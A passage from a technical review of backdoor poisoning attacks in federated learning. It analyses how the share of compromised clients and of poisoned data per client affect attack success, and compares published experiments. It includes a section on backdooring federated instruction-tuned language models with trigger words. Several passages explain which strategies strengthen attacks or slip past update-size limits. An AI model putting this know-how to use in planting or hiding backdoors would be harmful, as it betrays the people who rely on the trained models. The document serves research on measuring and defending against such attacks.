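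A high weight can't fully replace a high PDR, because it adds no variety. With only ten poisoned images, each weighted 49 times as heavily, the network may memorise them instead of learning to recognise the square on any sign in any light.

Papers also use $\alpha$ for other things. Feng and colleagues use it in their objective to weight avoiding anomaly detection, and use $1 - \alpha$ to weight the classification loss on both clean and poisoned data. An $\alpha$ of 0.9 therefore describes a nearly honest client in one paper, but a client trained mainly to avoid anomaly detection in Feng and colleagues' paper.

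### One client at three poisoning rates

Suppose, for example, that a compromised car has 500 images, 50 for each of ten signs. The attacker replaces some images of the other nine signs with triggered copies labelled "80", and the car makes five passes over the data. In total, it processes 50 poisoned examples at a poisoned data rate (PDR) of 0.02, 500 at 0.2 and 2,000 at 0.8.

A simple model shows how much the car learns from them. Let $p$ be the probability of "80" that the local model gives a typical triggered image, and let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is one half. Assume that each poisoned example raises $z$ by $c(1-p)$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Treating the steps as continuous, after $k$ poisoned examples

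$$z + e^z = z_0 + e^{z_0} + ck$$

where $z_0$ is the starting value. With $c = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 0.01, so that $z_0$ is about −4.6, the results are as follows.

| PDR | Poisoned images | Clean images of the other nine signs | Share of labels that are "80" | Probability of "80" on a triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 440 | 12% | about 0.4 |
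| 0.2 | 100 | 350 | 30% | about 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 50 | 90% | about 0.995 |

At a PDR of 0.04, the probability would be about 0.8, so ten more images double it. Going from 100 to 400 poisoned images adds less than two percentage points. The exact values depend on $c$, and the model leaves out the push from clean images and how the classifier learns to detect the square. But the shape of the curve comes from the shrinking push, which occurs in any classifier trained with this loss.

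The ASR should follow a similar curve. A triggered image counts as a success once "80" becomes the model's top answer, and most images reach that point within a fairly narrow range of PDRs. Above that range, only difficult images are left to raise the ASR, such as signs on which the square is small or blurred.

Some experimental results fit this account. Herath and colleagues note that BadNets, an early attack on ordinary centralised training, achieved a high ASR by poisoning a small fraction of the data. On MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues reached an ASR of 99.8% in the shared model with a PDR of 5 in 64 (about 0.08) and no scaling, but their attacker controlled 40% of the clients. With fewer compromised clients, averaging with honest updates would weaken what each one had learned, so a PDR that is enough locally might not be enough for the shared model.

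At a PDR of 0.8, the labels explain the damage to ordinary accuracy. A local model that classified every image as "80" would be right on 90% of its training data. Only five or six clean images of each other sign remain to counter this bias, so the car's model may start to classify signs without a square as "80", or lose the ability to tell the other signs apart. At a PDR of 0.2, about 39 clean images of each remain.

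A higher PDR also makes the update more unusual. At the start of training, the poisoned images push the "80" score up with a combined strength of about 10 at a PDR of 0.02, 99 at 0.2 and 396 at 0.8. An honest car could match the push of 99 if it had 200 images of one sign and the shared model gave the correct answer a probability of one half. With 500 images of one sign, it could match the push of 396 if the shared model gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.21. The shared model could plausibly be that poor early in training, but not once it is accurate.

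Compromised clients with the same goal also change the model in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues compared last-layer changes from ten clients with non-IID data, three of them malicious, and found that the malicious clients' changes were very similar while the honest clients' changes varied widely.

The attacker could also reach a PDR of 0.8 by adding 2,000 poisoned images to the original 500. Keeping all the clean images should reduce the damage to accuracy, but each training pass would take about five times as long. If the server weights clients by how much data they hold, the car's weight in the average would also grow, since it now holds 2,500 images. A client with 400 poisoned images and 100 clean ones would have the same PDR despite these differences.

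### Experiments that vary the rate

Nguyen and colleagues varied the PDR in 2023 to test whether FedGrad works at different attack strengths. By default, 25% of clients were compromised and half of each class's examples went to one group of clients, which makes the data moderately non-IID. The other defaults depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | PDR | Clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 10 |
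| MNIST | 0.08 | 20 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.5 | 30 |

A difference in ASR between these datasets could therefore come from the PDR, which varies sixfold, as easily as from the images.

The sweeps varied the compromised client rate, the poisoned data rate and the number of clients per round, with 500 rounds of training in each setting. They used EMNIST and an edge-case attack that limits how far the poisoned model can move from the shared one. With FedGrad, the attack success rate was about 8–10% in most settings. It changed a great deal across settings with some other defences, including Krum and FoolsGold, but was stable with others, such as FLAME.

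An ASR of 8–10% here means there was essentially no backdoor, because Nguyen and colleagues measured about 10% even without malicious clients. The FedGrad results therefore show that the defence kept working as the PDR changed, but not how a backdoor grows with the PDR. Plain averaging is not much more informative under this attack. In the main comparison on EMNIST, which ran for up to 1,000 rounds at the default PDR, it produced a model with an ASR of 100% and a main-task accuracy of 10%, so a higher PDR could not have raised the ASR.

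FedGrad depends on compromised clients sending similar updates, which Nguyen and colleagues expect because attackers typically use a high PDR. They also ran a test with 25% of clients compromised, in which four fifths of the malicious clients used a PDR of 0.15 and the rest used 0.5. The ASR stayed near 5% and main-task accuracy near 99.4%. This suggests that the defence doesn't need identical PDRs, but 0.15 is still high compared with the 0.02 in the example above, where poisoning changes the update too little to stand out from the normal differences between honest clients.

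Later attack studies have often varied something other than the poisoned data rate. In their 2026 experiments with semantic triggers, Herath and colleagues gave every malicious client the same number of triggered images within each task. Hao and colleagues varied a "poison ratio" from 1% to 50% in 2025, but in their experiments they defined it as the share of clients that are compromised, which is the CCR. Most of their triggers stopped improving at about 30%, but this does not show how much of each client's data the attacker needs to alter.

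The choice of images can matter even at a fixed PDR. Feng and colleagues estimate how much each image would contribute to the backdoor, poison only the most useful ones, and choose the trigger's position separately for each image. A hundred images selected this way may strengthen the backdoor in the local model more than a hundred random ones. To isolate the effect of the PDR, an experiment would have to keep the selection method, $\alpha$ and the number of malicious updates constant, and include rates low enough that the ASR has not levelled off.

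## The compromised client rate: selection, averaging and forgetting

A compromised client can change the shared model only in rounds when the server selects it. Even then, averaging dilutes its update, and updates from honest clients in later rounds gradually weaken the backdoor. The backdoor's strength at a given compromised client rate (CCR) depends on selection, averaging and this later forgetting.

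### How often the server selects a compromised client

Let $K$ be the number of compromised clients among $N$. If the server selects $m$ clients uniformly at random, the chance that exactly $c$ of them are compromised is

$$P(c_t = c) = \frac{\binom{K}{c}\binom{N-K}{m-c}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The numerator counts the ways to pick $c$ compromised and $m-c$ honest clients, and the denominator counts all possible groups of $m$. Setting $c = 0$ gives the chance of a fully honest round, so the chance of at least one compromised client is

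$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

The server draws each round's group independently, so poisoned rounds are $1/q$ rounds apart on average. The results for 100 cars, with ten selected per round, are as follows.

| CCR | Average number of compromised cars in a round | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more | Mean gap between poisoned rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 10 rounds |
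| 5% | 0.5 | 42% | 8% | 2.4 rounds |
| 10% | 1 | 67% | 26% | 1.5 rounds |
| 20% | 2 | 90% | 64% | 1.1 rounds |

The average number of compromised cars in a round grows in proportion to the CCR, but the chance that a round includes at least one levels off. Going from one compromised car to ten makes poisoned rounds nearly seven times as frequent. Going from ten to twenty mostly adds compromised cars to rounds that would already be poisoned. This helps split triggers such as DBA, which work best when several attackers take part in the same round. At a CCR of 5%, several take part together in only about one round in 13.

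When $N$ is very large, $q$ is close to $1-(1-\text{CCR})^m$. Selecting more clients per round then makes poisoned rounds more frequent, but each client carries less weight, and the average round share remains equal to the CCR. This fits the finding in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on most attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy. The exception was an attack that used hugely enlarged updates against plain averaging, where selecting a compromised client once is enough to ruin the model.

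All these figures assume that every client is equally likely to be selected, which is not true if the server prefers clients with good radio channels.

### What averaging leaves of one update

With equal weights, the change in the shared model in one round is

$$\frac{c_t}{m}\,\Delta_A + \Big(1-\frac{c_t}{m}\Big)\Delta_H$$

where $\Delta_A$ is the average compromised update and $\Delta_H$ the average honest one. Over many rounds, the average weight on $\Delta_A$ is exactly the CCR.

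The effect on triggered images is not proportional to this weight, though. In the earlier example, local training on a compromised car with a poisoned data rate (PDR) of 0.2 raised the probability $p$ of "80" on a triggered image from 0.01 to about 0.98. On the scale $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, this is a rise of 8.3, from −4.6 to about 3.7. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that $z$ changes in proportion to the parameters and that honest updates do not affect it. If one of the ten selected cars is compromised, $z$ rises by 0.83 in the shared model, and the probability of "80" rises from 0.01 to only about 0.02. With three compromised cars it reaches about 0.11, and with five about 0.39.

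A single poisoned round looks like a failure, but the next compromised car starts from the slightly shifted model. If each poisoned round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the probability passes one half after eight such rounds. At a CCR of 1%, that takes about 80 rounds of training, during which the honest clients' updates counteract the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw both effects when they trained compromised clients on poisoned data without enlarging their updates. Averaging cancelled most of these clients' contribution, and the shared model quickly forgot the rest. The attack became much weaker as more clients took part in each round.

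### How honest rounds wear the backdoor away

A simple recurrence can illustrate the balance between renewal and forgetting. It is not a fitted model. Let $b_t$ be the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as strong as in a compromised client's own local model). Assume that every compromised client restores the strength to 1 in its local model, and that every honest client's training removes a fraction $h$ of whatever strength it receives. If $s_t = c_t/m$ is the round share, averaging gives

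$$b_{t+1} = s_t + (1-s_t)(1-h)\,b_t$$

In a fully honest round, the strength simply shrinks by the factor $1-h$. With $h = 0.05$, it halves every 13 or 14 honest rounds. If the attack continues indefinitely, the average strength settles at

$$b^* = \frac{\text{CCR}}{\text{CCR} + h\,(1-\text{CCR})}$$

| Forgetting per honest round ($h$) | CCR 1% | CCR 5% | CCR 10% | CCR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
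| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Attack strength depends on the CCR relative to the forgetting rate. Making the backdoor fade five times more slowly helps the attacker about as much as compromising five times as many clients. A backdoor that honest training barely weakens can therefore succeed at a CCR where an ordinary one fails.

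These are long-run averages, and at a low CCR the strength fluctuates around them. With $h = 0.05$ and one compromised car taking part in every tenth round, the strength rises to 0.22 after each poisoned update and falls to 0.14 before the next.

The forgetting rate depends largely on whether honest clients' data overlaps with the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors that made an image classifier label certain cars as birds. The backdoor lasted longer with cars in front of a striped wall than with green cars, and they suspected that green cars were closer to honest clients' data. In a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, backdoors that began with a common phrase tended to fade sooner, as did those that ended in an infrequent word. In this model, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and a client updates only those for words in its own data. Honest clients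 therefore seldom change the parameters that a rare trigger phrase relies on.

One of their observations does not fit the recurrence. In the image task, the backdoor's success dropped soon after the attack and then rose again without any further malicious update. They explain that the attacker, by using a low learning rate, had found a backdoored model very close to the shared one. Honest training first moved the shared model away from it and later, with high likelihood, settled on a model that contained the backdoor. An experimenter who stopped measuring during the dip would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had gone.

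Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate made a fixed trigger take hold faster and reach a higher attack success rate (ASR) during the attack, but also made the model forget it faster afterwards. A rate of 0.1 slowed the attack and made the backdoor last longer. In the recurrence, multiplying the whole change by a server learning rate changes how quickly the strength approaches $b^*$, but not $b^*$ itself. The slower runs may therefore have reached a lower ASR because the attack ended before they levelled off. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

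### Why one amplified update can do the work of many

Everything so far assumes that compromised and honest updates are similar in size. In model replacement, the attacker enlarges an update by a factor $\gamma$, so its effective weight is $\gamma/m$, and the long-run average weight of the compromised updates is $\gamma \times \text{CCR}$ instead of the CCR. An attacker who controls one car in 100 and uses $\gamma = 10$ contributes as much as one who controls ten cars and does not enlarge their updates.

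The amplified backdoor also arrives all at once, so honest rounds cannot erase it while it is still weak. The CCR then mainly determines how long the attacker has to wait, which is ten rounds on average when one car in 100 is compromised.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared amplified malicious updates with plain data poisoning in 2018. The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round in the image task (CIFAR-10) and 100 of 83,293 in the Reddit task. In both, they multiplied malicious updates by 100. One such update immediately raised the backdoor's success to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy, while one round of data poisoning failed to introduce a backdoor. They also measured the backdoor's average success over 100 rounds, with attackers acting whenever the server selected them. On CIFAR-10, amplification with 1% of clients compromised did as well as data poisoning with 20%.

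That ratio of 20 is partly due to their server settings. The server divided the sum of the ten CIFAR-10 updates by 100 instead of ten, so the shared model moved only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models. Ordinary poisoned updates each had a weight of 1/100 and only 100 rounds for their effect to accumulate, while the multiplier of 100 cancelled this weight exactly.

On Reddit, about eight compromised clients (0.01%) were enough for an average success of 50%. With 100 clients per round, the server would select one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds, so the result depended on very few amplified updates. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning needed for a similar effect. The introduction gives 400, or about 0.5%, but the results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, amplification reduced the number needed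 by a factor of at least 50.

The CCR limits the attack again if the server limits the size of updates. Suppose the server shrinks any update longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$. Then $c_t$ compromised clients can move the shared model by at most $c_t\tau/m$ in a round, or $\text{CCR} \times \tau$ on average. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where all the attackers sent amplified updates in a single round, the ASR was 99.4% under plain averaging and 0.0% with a size limit. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reports a similar drop, from 100% to 10.3%, for updates multiplied by ten. A clean ten-class model would score about the same as the lower figure if the test set included the target class.

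A size limit has much less effect on an attacker who sends unamplified updates over many rounds. When Dao and colleagues let attackers do this for 300 rounds, a fixed trigger reached an ASR of 48.9% with the limit and 58.2% without it.

### Experiments with different numbers of attackers

Lin and colleagues (2023) placed zero to four compromised clients among the ten in every round. They call this the proportion of compromised clients, but the experiment varies the round share. After ten rounds without a defence, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 69.1% with one attacker per round, 82.2% with two, 83.9% with three and 85.5% with four. Most of the effect came from the first attacker, and three more added only about 16 points. The recurrence levels off similarly, with strengths of 0.55, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.93 for one to four attackers after ten rounds if $h = 0.05$.

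On MNIST, the same attack with one attacker per round still had an ASR of zero after ten rounds, while two or more attackers planted the backdoor. One would expect this if the backdoor has to pass a threshold before the model's top answer changes. One attacker among the ten clients in each round corresponds to a CCR of 10%, so the experiment doesn't test lower rates. It also fixes the number of attackers per round, whereas with random selection at a CCR of 10%, a third of rounds would contain no attacker.

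Dao and colleagues (2025) included this element of chance by selecting clients at random in each round. They compromised 10% of clients, attacked for 300 rounds, and then trained for 300 rounds without attacks. The server used plain averaging. The table gives the ASR averaged over the last 30 attack rounds, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack ended for which the ASR stayed above 50%.

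| Attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Lifespan, CIFAR-10 | ASR, FEMNIST | Lifespan, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case images | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger against the shared model instead of using a fixed pattern. With the CCR held at 10%, the ASR ranged from 0.2% to 100%, so whether 10% of clients are enough depends on the type of attack and the dataset.

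A lifespan of 299 means that the backdoor outlasted the measurement. Edge-case images on CIFAR-10 have a lifespan of zero because their ASR was already below 50% when the attack ended, so the zero does not show that the model forgot them quickly.

Experiments with EDBA, another attack that keeps adjusting its trigger, varied the CCR itself. The server selected 10 of 200 clients per round, and the attacker controlled 10%, 15% or 25% of the 200. The expected shares of rounds with at least one compromised client are about 66%, 81% and 95%, by the hypergeometric formula. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the backdoor was strong even at a CCR of 10%. At 15% and 25%, the ASR quickly approached 100% and stayed there. The backdoor lasted longer as the CCR rose. In a separate test on non-IID data, one compromised client in every tenth round was enough for an ASR of 95.7%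 on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The paper concludes that above a small threshold the backdoor is "effectively irreversible" under standard aggregation. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since the experiments cover one family of triggers and a limited number of honest rounds. But the experiments do show that a CCR of 10% is well above what such an attack needs.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, reduced the number of compromised clients to one. Their server selected 10 of 100 clients per round, so over the 50 rounds of the attack it would select the compromised client five times on average. It would select that client at most twice in about 11% of such runs, and never in 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues averaged the ASR over the ten rounds after the attack, for mildly non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.9$) and extremely non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.1$).

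| Attack | Compromised clients out of 100 | ASR, mildly non-IID | ASR, extremely non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | not reported |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 17.0% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | not reported |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 99.99% |

Neurotoxin, which concentrates the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, depended heavily on the CCR, but DOPA did not. DOPA optimises the trigger on several simulated local models so that the same trigger works on many versions of the shared model. Its ASR stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under several aggregation rules.

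Part of this success may not come from poisoning. Dao and colleagues found that IBA's optimised trigger had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the trigger exploited weaknesses already in the clean model. Training by honest clients wouldn't necessarily remove such a weakness, so it could also look like a very durable backdoor. DOPA's main results don't include a run with the optimised trigger and zero compromised clients, so it isn't clear how much of the 100% was due to the one compromised client.

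### Which honest clients are most affected

Non-IID data can weaken an attack as well as hide it. In the table above, A3FL with one client fell from 99.2% to 17.0% when the clients' data became more uneven. Differences among the attackers' own datasets can also weaken an attack. Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon, another durability-enhancing attack, with attackers who either shared one dataset or each had their own. Separate datasets made the malicious updates point in different directions, so they reinforced one another less and honest training overwrote them more easily. Ten compromised clients with different data may therefore produce a weaker attack than ten with identical data, even at the same CCR.

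These experiments report a single ASR for the shared model, which gives little information about individual clients. Every client receives the same model, so any difference between them comes from the inputs they encounter. The model misclassifies a triggered image when the score for "80" exceeds the score for the true sign. If the backdoor adds 5 to the score for "80", the model still recognizes a stop sign that normally leads "80" by 8 points, but misclassifies a falling-rocks sign that leads by only 3.

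Signs with small leads are probably those that few clients have photographed. If so, cars in unusual surroundings, such as the car on mountain roads, would be most exposed to a weak backdoor, even if the average ASR is low. This follows from how a classifier chooses its answer, but testing it would require measuring the ASR separately on each honest client's data.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

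Many attack papers assume that 10–25% of clients are compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for large deployments such as Google's Gboard keyboard, where 25% of about a billion installations would be 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only alters data, and 0.01% for one who takes over the training software, which requires breaking into the device.

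They argue largely from cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, rent access to a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much control could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too.

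The two percentages are estimates based on surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of compromised devices. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they had good knowledge of one very well-protected system.

At these rates, the server selects no compromised clients in most rounds. If it selects 50 clients per round, a CCR of 0.1% poisons about one round in 20, and a CCR of 0.01% poisons about one in 200. In the recurrence, a CCR of 0.01% can hold the backdoor at half strength only if $h$ is also about 0.0001, which means the backdoor would take nearly 7,000 honest rounds to halve.

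Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even plain averaging reached high accuracy at these rates, but their attacks tried to lower accuracy on all inputs, so this doesn't settle the matter for backdoors. They also measured the highest accuracy that the model achieved in any round, so a model that trained well and was then ruined by one very large update could still score well. Their figures for handwritten characters are inconsistent too, with a loss of 10 points from model poisoning at 0.01% in the introduction but about 2 in the results section. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their backdoor in the Reddit model at the same rate, 0.01%, by amplifying their updates. A low CCR is therefore reassuring only if the server also limits update size.

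The estimates also assume that the operator keeps out fake clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, argue that the literature confuses two situations. In well-protected systems such as Gboard or Apple's Siri, an attacker has to compromise real devices and may control less than 1% of clients. Where an app runs on insecure third-party software, the attacker can instead register fake clients, many of them emulated on one machine, and control more than 10%. They also describe an intermediate attacker, who compromises a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake clients more effective. Their examples are security cameras and Wi-Fi routers, since criminals already sell access to hijacked ones. Houmansadr also co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*, so the later paper narrows the earlier claim to certain systems more than it contradicts it.

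*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) pointed out that if all clients have equal influence, an attacker with enough fake clients can outweigh any number of honest ones. A few real devices can be enough to create them. If four of 100 cars are compromised and each registers five extra accounts, the CCR rises from 4% to 20% (24 of 120 clients).

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) separately varied the share of malicious clients, from 4% to 40%, and the number of fake nodes per malicious client, from five to nine. Increasing either helped the attacker. Adding real malicious clients had the more immediate effect because they also brought more data for designing the attack.

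Small wireless systems are another exception. Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates for phones apply to systems with at least a few thousand clients. A base station that trains a model with 100 cars can't have a CCR of 0.01%, because one compromised car is 1%. An attacker could reach that CCR by buying one car, and a single client succeeded at the same CCR in the DOPA experiments.

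## How the two rates combine, and how to read published comparisons

An attacker who can poison 5% of all the training data can concentrate the poisoned examples on a few clients or spread them over many. In a very simple version of federated learning, this choice makes no difference on average, because only the product of the compromised client rate (CCR) and the poisoned data rate (PDR) matters. Under more realistic conditions, spreading the examples over many clients is often the stronger attack.

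### The product rule

The following is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose all clients hold the same number of examples, the server selects clients uniformly at random and weights them equally, and each selected client takes a single gradient step using all its data. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let $g_P$ be the average gradient over poisoned examples and $g_C$ the average over clean ones, both calculated at the shared model $G^t$. Assume each average has the same value on every client.

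An honest client's gradient is then $g_C$, and a compromised client's is $\text{PDR}\,g_P + (1-\text{PDR})\,g_C$. The average round share equals the CCR, so the expected average gradient is

$$\text{CCR}\times\text{PDR}\; g_P + (1-\text{CCR}\times\text{PDR})\; g_C$$

In the earlier example of 100 cars with 500 images each, ten cars hold 250 poisoned images each when the CCR is 0.1 and the PDR is 0.5, and fifty cars hold 50 each when the CCR is 0.5 and the PDR is 0.1. Both attacks poison 2,500 of the 50,000 images, or 5%, and both give $g_P$ an expected weight of 0.05. On average, the server takes the same step as it would if it had all 50,000 images in one place.

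### What breaks the rule

Clients usually take many steps per round, and only the first starts from $G^t$. By the later steps, the push from each poisoned image has shrunk. In the simple learning model used earlier for a single car, five passes over the data with 50 poisoned images raise $z$, the log-odds of "80" on a triggered image, by 7.5. Using five times as many poisoned images, 250, raises it by 9.4, which is only 25% more.

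Averaging then multiplies the local effect by the round share. As before, the table assumes that $z$ changes in proportion to the parameters and that honest updates do not change it.

| | Ten cars, 250 poisoned images each | Fifty cars, 50 poisoned images each |
|---|---|---|
| CCR and PDR | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.1 |
| Poisoned share of all data | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of "80" in a compromised car's local model | 0.99 | 0.95 |
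| Average rise in $z$ in the shared model in the first round | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Probability of "80" in the shared model after that rise | 0.025 | 0.3 |
| Rounds with no compromised car | 33% | 0.06% |

Spreading the same images over five times as many cars makes the first-round effect about four times as large. The exact ratio depends on the model's constants, but the effect grows because of the shrinking push.

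Experiments also show that poisoning more of a client's data does not always strengthen the attack. In *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021), a single malicious client failed to plant a backdoor in the shared model even when all of its data was malicious. Its update stayed about equally unusual throughout training, which would be expected if the client had to reintroduce the backdoor in every round. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (2022) trained agents to follow navigation instructions. For one of its two models, a larger poisoned fraction lowered the attack success rate (ASR). The paper suggests that heavy poisoning had impaired the agent's understanding of scenes, including its ability to recognise the trigger. The attack can therefore weaken even when the product of the two rates rises.

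The poisoned share of the data also varies from round to round, and some rounds include no attacker. The two attacks in the table have the same average share, but its standard deviation is about 4.5 percentage points with ten compromised cars and 1.5 with fifty. Over a long run of single-step rounds, these fluctuations would mostly cancel out. They matter more if the attack is short, or if the backdoor fades noticeably between poisoned rounds.

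A limit on update size also favours spreading the poisoned data over more cars. If the updates of the ten heavily poisoned cars are twice as long as the limit, the server halves them, and the weight of their poisoned part in the average falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the updates of the fifty lightly poisoned cars stay below the limit, their poisoned part keeps its full 5% weight. *Anomaly Localization* supports the assumption that lighter poisoning makes an update less conspicuous. When the malicious share of the client's data was 1 in 50, its update deviated much less than when the share was 1 in 10 or all the data was malicious.

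With non-IID data, $g_P$ differs between clients. A car with few stop signs in its data can't have much effect on how the model classifies stop signs with a yellow square, whatever its PDR. So two attacks with equal products may differ because they use different cars, and they may also affect different honest clients. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) measures attack success on each client's own test data and reports the most affected clients separately from the average.

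### Experiments that vary both rates

In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) varied the CCR and the PDR separately while testing a defence. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the server selected half of 50 clients at random each round. The attacker added a trigger only to pictures of planes and labelled them "horse". If the 50,000 training images were divided equally, each compromised client had only 12 or 13 poisoned pictures at a PDR of 1.25%. The results below are for two settings without a defence. Setting A has a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 64, and setting B has 0.05 and 128. Clients make two passes over their data in both.

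| Training setting | CCR | PDR | Poisoned share of all data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1.25% | 0.25% | 85.5% |
| A | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 96.6% |
| A | 20% | 5% | 1% | 98.4% |
| B | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 92.1% |
| B | 40% | 2.5% | 1% | 99.6% |

Two of these runs poison 1% of all the data, and their ASRs differ by only 1.2 points. This is weak evidence for the product rule because the two runs used different training settings, and both ASRs are so close to 100% that a large difference in backdoor strength would hardly show.

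The smaller differences are also hard to interpret. In another table, Syros and colleagues report an ASR of 93.9% for setting A at the rates in the first row, 8.4 points higher than the 85.5% above. For setting B, the same table gives 96.5% at a PDR of 1.25%, higher than the 92.1% at twice that PDR. Variation between runs or measuring in a different round could explain this. Either way, a difference of a few points between two single results is weak evidence about the effect of either rate.

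Training settings also affect attack strength. Syros and colleagues fixed the CCR at 20% and the PDR at 1.25%, then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local passes over the data. Ten combinations had an ASR above 85% with acceptable main-task accuracy, while the backdoor was weaker in others. Ten or twenty local passes tended to weaken the attack. The researchers attribute this to each local model fitting its own data more closely, so that averaging dilutes the backdoor more.

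Honest clients' training settings also affect attack strength. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) fixed the CCR at 10% and tested four attacks, including A3FL and FCBA. In all four, the honest clients' learning rate strongly affected the highest ASR the attack could reach. Readers therefore can't predict the result from a paper that reports both rates but omits the learning rate.

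The 100% ceiling on ASR can also hide the effect of the rates. *Let's Focus* (2024) kept one attacker and reduced the number of clients from ten to five, which doubled the attacker's share of the average but did not double the ASR. An ASR that is already above 50% can't double, so we can infer little from this result about how the backdoor's strength changed.

A trigger can also work without any poisoning, as IBA's does. Hao and colleagues found a remarkably high attack success rate (ASR) even with 1% of clients compromised, although the server would seldom select the one compromised client. They conclude that their optimised trigger can activate the target class even if no client has trained on it. Experimenters need to subtract the ASR that a trigger achieves without poisoning before attributing any effect to the two rates.

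### A test with language models

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) offers a more informative test. It studies federated instruction tuning, in which clients jointly train an existing language model on examples of questions and good answers. The experiments used ten clients with IID data and two models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. In each of 100 rounds, every client made one pass over its data and updated only a small set of added parameters. The trigger was either a common word, "Firstly", or a rare string of letters such as "cf".

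The attacker in this study publishes poisoned examples, which honest clients unknowingly include in their training data. Because the attacker controls no clients, the CCR is, strictly speaking, zero. The share of clients that hold poisoned data, which Zhao and colleagues call $\rho$, takes the CCR's place in the calculation.

When Zhao and colleagues distributed the poisoned data evenly over all the clients, so that $\rho$ was 1, a poison ratio of only 0.02 gave an ASR above 70%. In another experiment, a higher poison ratio of 0.1 gave an ASR below 1% because only one client in ten was affected. The ASR rose above 60% when four in ten were.

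| Affected clients | Poison ratio on each | Poisoned share of all data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 1% | below 1% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.02 | 2% | above 70% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.1 | 4% | above 60% |

Multiplying the two rates resolves most of the conflict, since the attack that failed also had the least poisoned data overall. The product may not explain everything, because four affected clients had twice as much poisoned data in total as ten lightly affected ones, yet their reported ASR is, if anything, lower. Saturation within each client would have this effect. The results are only lower bounds ("above 60%" could be 75%), so they suggest but don't prove that spreading the poisoned data across more clients helps the attacker.

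This reading also assumes that the poison ratio is a share of each affected client's data. The heading above the first experiment, "Poisoning Ratio per Client", supports this, but the description of the second experiment doesn't define the ratio. If 0.1 were a share of all the data, the single affected client would hold only poisoned examples, and 10% of all the data would be poisoned whether one client or four were affected. The rise from below 1% to above 60% would then come entirely from spreading the same amount of poisoned data over more clients, and the product rule would explain none of it.

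Zhao and colleagues also found that the lowest poison ratio that gives an ASR of 60% falls as more clients are affected. Under the product rule, this ratio should halve whenever the number of affected clients doubles. They changed the ratio in steps of 0.01, which is too coarse to check the prediction when most clients are affected. For example, if the required ratio at $\rho = 1$ is between 0.01 and 0.02, poisoned samples could make up anywhere from 1% to 2% of all the data.

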